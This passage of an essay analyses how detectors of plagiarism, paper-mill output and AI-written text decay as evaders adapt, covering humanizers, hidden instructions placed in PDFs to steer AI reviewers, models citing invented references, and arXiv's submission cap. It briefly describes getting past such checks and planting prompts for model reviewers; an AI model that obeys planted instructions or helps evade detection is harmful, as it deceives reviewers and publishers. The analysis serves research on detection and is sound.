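The inequality treats the effort needed to disguise a text as fixed. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues let it depend on the text. Their evader looks for the changes that get a text past the detector with the least effort, and makes them only if getting past is worth that effort. A paper with six of the less obvious tortured phrases needs two repairs to get below the screener's threshold of five, but a paper with 60 needs 56. A detector can therefore keep catching the worst texts after the borderline ones have started to get past it.

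Dalvi and colleagues also built a spam filter designed to handle such changes, which did much better than an ordinary filter. But they assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer didn't expect the filter to adapt. They also mostly analyzed a single move by each side, whereas detector vendors and humanizer companies keep responding to each other.

*Strategic Classification* models a designer who publishes a rule before the people it classifies respond, and those people needn't be dishonest. In the paper's example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child will do at school, but if schools admitted children on that basis, parents could fill an attic with unread books. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. The law explains why "delve" became a worse sign of AI use after researchers named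 it, but it doesn't predict how long a measure will last.

A designer who knows how hard it is to raise a score can set the cutoff to allow for it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which everyone with a score of at least 50 deserves to pass. If people can add at most two points, a published cutoff of 52 sorts them perfectly. But those who deserved to pass with 50 or 51 now have to work for the extra points, much as honest students spend time making their essays look more human. The method also fails if the undeserving can add any number of points as easily as one, which is roughly what humanizers promise.

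### The cases compared

In this table, the signal is whatever the detector looks for in a text.

| Detection method | What the signal depends on | Can evaders test against it? | Is the signal public? | How soon adaptation appeared | What remained useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity checkers | Shared wording and a stored source | Often | Yes, if the source is | Testers were studying paraphrase by 2006 | Finding and proving unchanged copying |
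| SCIgen detectors | A fixed grammar | Yes | Yes | Little in 16 years | Almost all of it |
| Tortured phrases | A spinner's crude thesaurus | Yes, with other software | Yes | Unclear, but ChatGPT arrived the next year | Finding older papers |
| Tell-tale words | Models' preferences | Yes, by reading | Yes | Within weeks for "delve" | Estimating AI use across many papers |
| Cancer-paper classifier | Reused templates | Only by submitting | No | Too early to tell | Choosing papers for people to check |
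| AI-text detectors | Style of AI text | Often | Only in part | Humanizers were popular within about two years | Catching undisguised text |
| Watermarks | Word choices biased by a key | Rarely | No | Too early to tell | Catching lightly edited text from marked models |
| Hidden instructions | A reviewer giving the PDF to a model | Yes, by searching the PDF | The method is, the phrases needn't be | Reviewers found them in the same year | Catching careless reviewers |

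The dates are when somebody noticed adaptation, which may have begun long before. Eight cases are also too few to separate causes that tend to occur together, but they are enough to test some common explanations.

One explanation is that detectors decay quickly when evaders have free access to them. Similarity checkers and AI-text detectors fit this, but the SCIgen case doesn't. Anyone could use the detector SciDetect from 2015, and people still submitted the same kind of generated nonsense. Free access therefore helps people adapt only if they already have a reason to.

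A detector's rule probably won't stay secret. *Strategic Classification* points out that information about a classifier can leak, and that outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people estimating a secret rule from the data they can see. Paper mills see many more decisions than a student does, so secrecy should work better against students.

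The tortured-phrase list is public, but the Problematic Paper Screener doesn't accept uploads, so nobody can test a draft on it. That restriction offers little protection, because the Screener's FAQ refers people with drafts to other software, including a commercial tool that screens for tortured phrases.

Easy-to-use substitute tools are a better explanation for why detection decays. The humanizer in the student example undid the effect of doubling the penalty. ChatGPT gave plagiarists a similarly easy way to avoid tortured phrases, though these didn't vanish at once. A substitute doesn't help people who don't know they need one or don't bother to use it.

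Whether the signal is related to the quality of the text also seems to matter. Writers can drop "delve" without losing anything, but tortured phrases are real faults, and repairing them takes knowledge of the field that many copiers lack. A similar idea appears in an experiment in *Strategic Classification* on spam in a Brazilian social network. A spammer who wants people to click on a link to malware can't remove the link without defeating the purpose of the message. Adaptation is slower when removing the signal takes knowledge or defeats the writer's purpose, and signals unrelated to quality are usually easy to remove.

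When publishers act slowly on flags, or not at all, evaders have little reason to adapt. Getting caught is unlikely with or without a disguise, so p − q is close to zero. This is a large part of why SCIgen's fingerprints stayed useful for so long, though the nonsense papers persisted too.

Partial enforcement may be worse for the detector, because if only a few publishers reject flagged papers, mills can learn what gets flagged and still sell the rejected papers elsewhere.

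Signals that are becoming less reliable for detection can still help estimate how common a practice is. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used the unusually high frequency of certain style words to estimate that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. A single author who avoids "delve" lowers such an estimate only slightly.

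### Why invented references are different

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. To evade a detector that looks for these citations, an author has to check the references and delete or replace the invented ones, which corrects a real fault and is what honest authors should do anyway.

Invented references have become much more common. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references are always hard to find, so they counted only the increase in missing ones since language models became common. They estimated that four collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most of the affected papers contained only a few.

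Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, cite an audit that found fabricated references in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. Fabricated references have also increased at computing conferences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found them in nearly 300 papers from three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references at a computing education conference rose from three to 17 in one year.

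This growth doesn't show that the signal will last, because few authors were getting caught. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of nonexistent references got past arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. When preprints from the biology server bioRxiv later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the nonexistent references were still there.

Automatic checks for invented references make many mistakes. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references from three documents, having first checked every reference by hand:

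| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker caught all but one of the faulty references, but more than half of its flags were wrong. The flags are much too unreliable to use as a verdict on authors, though they are quite useful as a list of references to check, because a person can usually settle each case by searching for the paper.

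The AI conference ICLR used its checks in this way in 2026. Its software also produced many false positives, for instance when authors translated the title of a foreign paper into English, so at least three people reviewed every paper with flagged references. The organizers rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references and allowed appeals. They trusted AI-text detectors much less. When two detectors both rated a review as entirely AI-generated, the organizers told the responsible area chair, who could consider this when judging the review's quality.

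Models that check their sources could soon make fabricated references a much rarer signal. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models to give references from memory. Depending on the model, between 11.4% and 56.8% of the references couldn't be confirmed in scholarly databases. A few of those were probably real, since a web search found eight in a sample of 75. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of unconfirmed references, above the older Haiku 3.5.

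*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that models with web search still invented 3% to 13% of the links they cited. Giving three models a link checker of just 83 lines of code cut the share of broken links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model did worse because it kept suggesting links that the checker had rejected. References to papers are harder to check than links, but a model with access to a scholarly database could check them in much the same way.

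An author could then submit a paper with a perfect reference list without having read any of the sources. The detector would catch fewer careless authors, though readers could at least find the sources. Somebody would still have to read them to see whether they support the paper.

### What slows decay

Authors can't revise a published paper to evade a newer detector, so publishers can screen old papers again with new methods. Suppose new methods give a 5% chance each year of exposing a fraudulent paper that has escaped so far. Over ten years, the chance of exposure is about 40%, and the author couldn't have tested the paper against detectors that didn't exist yet. This deters people only if a late retraction still hurts them, and it may not hurt a mill that the customer has already paid.

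Rescreening also gives honest authors more chances to be wrongly flagged, so it suits evidence that people can inspect, such as a copied passage or a missing source. Even missing sources can become harder to spot. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing a work with that title. An invented reference that other authors copied could eventually pass this test.

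Retraining a detector shortens the time a disguise works. The mill in the first example needed 17 papers to recover the cost of its templates. If a retrained detector started catching its papers after ten, the mill would lose money. Retraining requires constant work from the vendor and sometimes produces more false positives, as it did when Pangram Labs trained on humanized text.

Random checks save money but can fail to deter cheating. If the university in the student example checked only a third of essays, a disguise would be worth only a third as much, and the second student would no longer rewrite the essay. But both students would cheat, because they would be unlikely to get caught. Random selection makes more sense for a check that is too expensive to use on everyone and that a disguise can't beat, such as an oral examination, since rewriting an essay doesn't help a student answer questions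 about it.

### Measures that need no detection

In research that Goldbach cites, England's university regulator and Advance HE found it "frequently possible" for students to use AI in ways that nobody can reliably detect. Supervised assessment avoids the need to judge where a finished text came from. In a supervised written exam, a student can't use a humanizer without smuggling one in. But exams can't replace every essay, because students can't do several weeks of research in an exam room.

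Goldbach would rather assess the record of a student's drafts, and reasonably objects that oral examinations favor people who think quickly and speak comfortably. But Goldbach, who sells software for documenting the writing process, also says that a paraphrasing tool can't fake such a record, which seems too optimistic. A student could ask a language model for a few weak early drafts, and would have good reason to once drafts counted toward the grade.

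Preprint servers have tried limiting what they accept. SocArXiv, a social-science server, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Cohen (2026), its director, explains that the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy.

arXiv went further on October 1, 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced a limit on submissions for everyone, calling it a stopgap while arXiv improved its moderation. According to Gault (2026), each person may submit two papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time. arXiv had received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small share of authors were taking up a disproportionate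 amount of the moderators' time with low-quality papers.

The cap followed several other measures. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to be endorsed by an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-generated work. A researcher quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that arXiv could enforce such a policy on that scale. A cap is much easier to enforce because arXiv only has to count submissions, not judge them.

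Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, though both months had 22 weekdays. Submissions had doubled in two years, so average growth before the cap was about 2.9% a month. There is no sign yet that the cap slowed growth, though one month is too short to be sure. The monthly total also can't show whether the cap stopped the heaviest submitters while many other people submitted one or two papers each. If so, the moderators' time would at least be shared more fairly.

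People can get around the submission cap without disguising their text. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different coauthors take turns submitting. A group producing low-quality papers could do the same, although new submitters would need endorsements, and Avasthi (2026) notes that rejected papers count toward the limit.

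Avasthi mainly objects that arXiv now limits researchers' submissions according to how much time its volunteers have, even if AI has made those researchers faster. The cap applies whether or not a researcher used AI, so nobody is wrongly accused of using it. But a researcher with three good papers in a month has to hold one back or find a coauthor to submit it.
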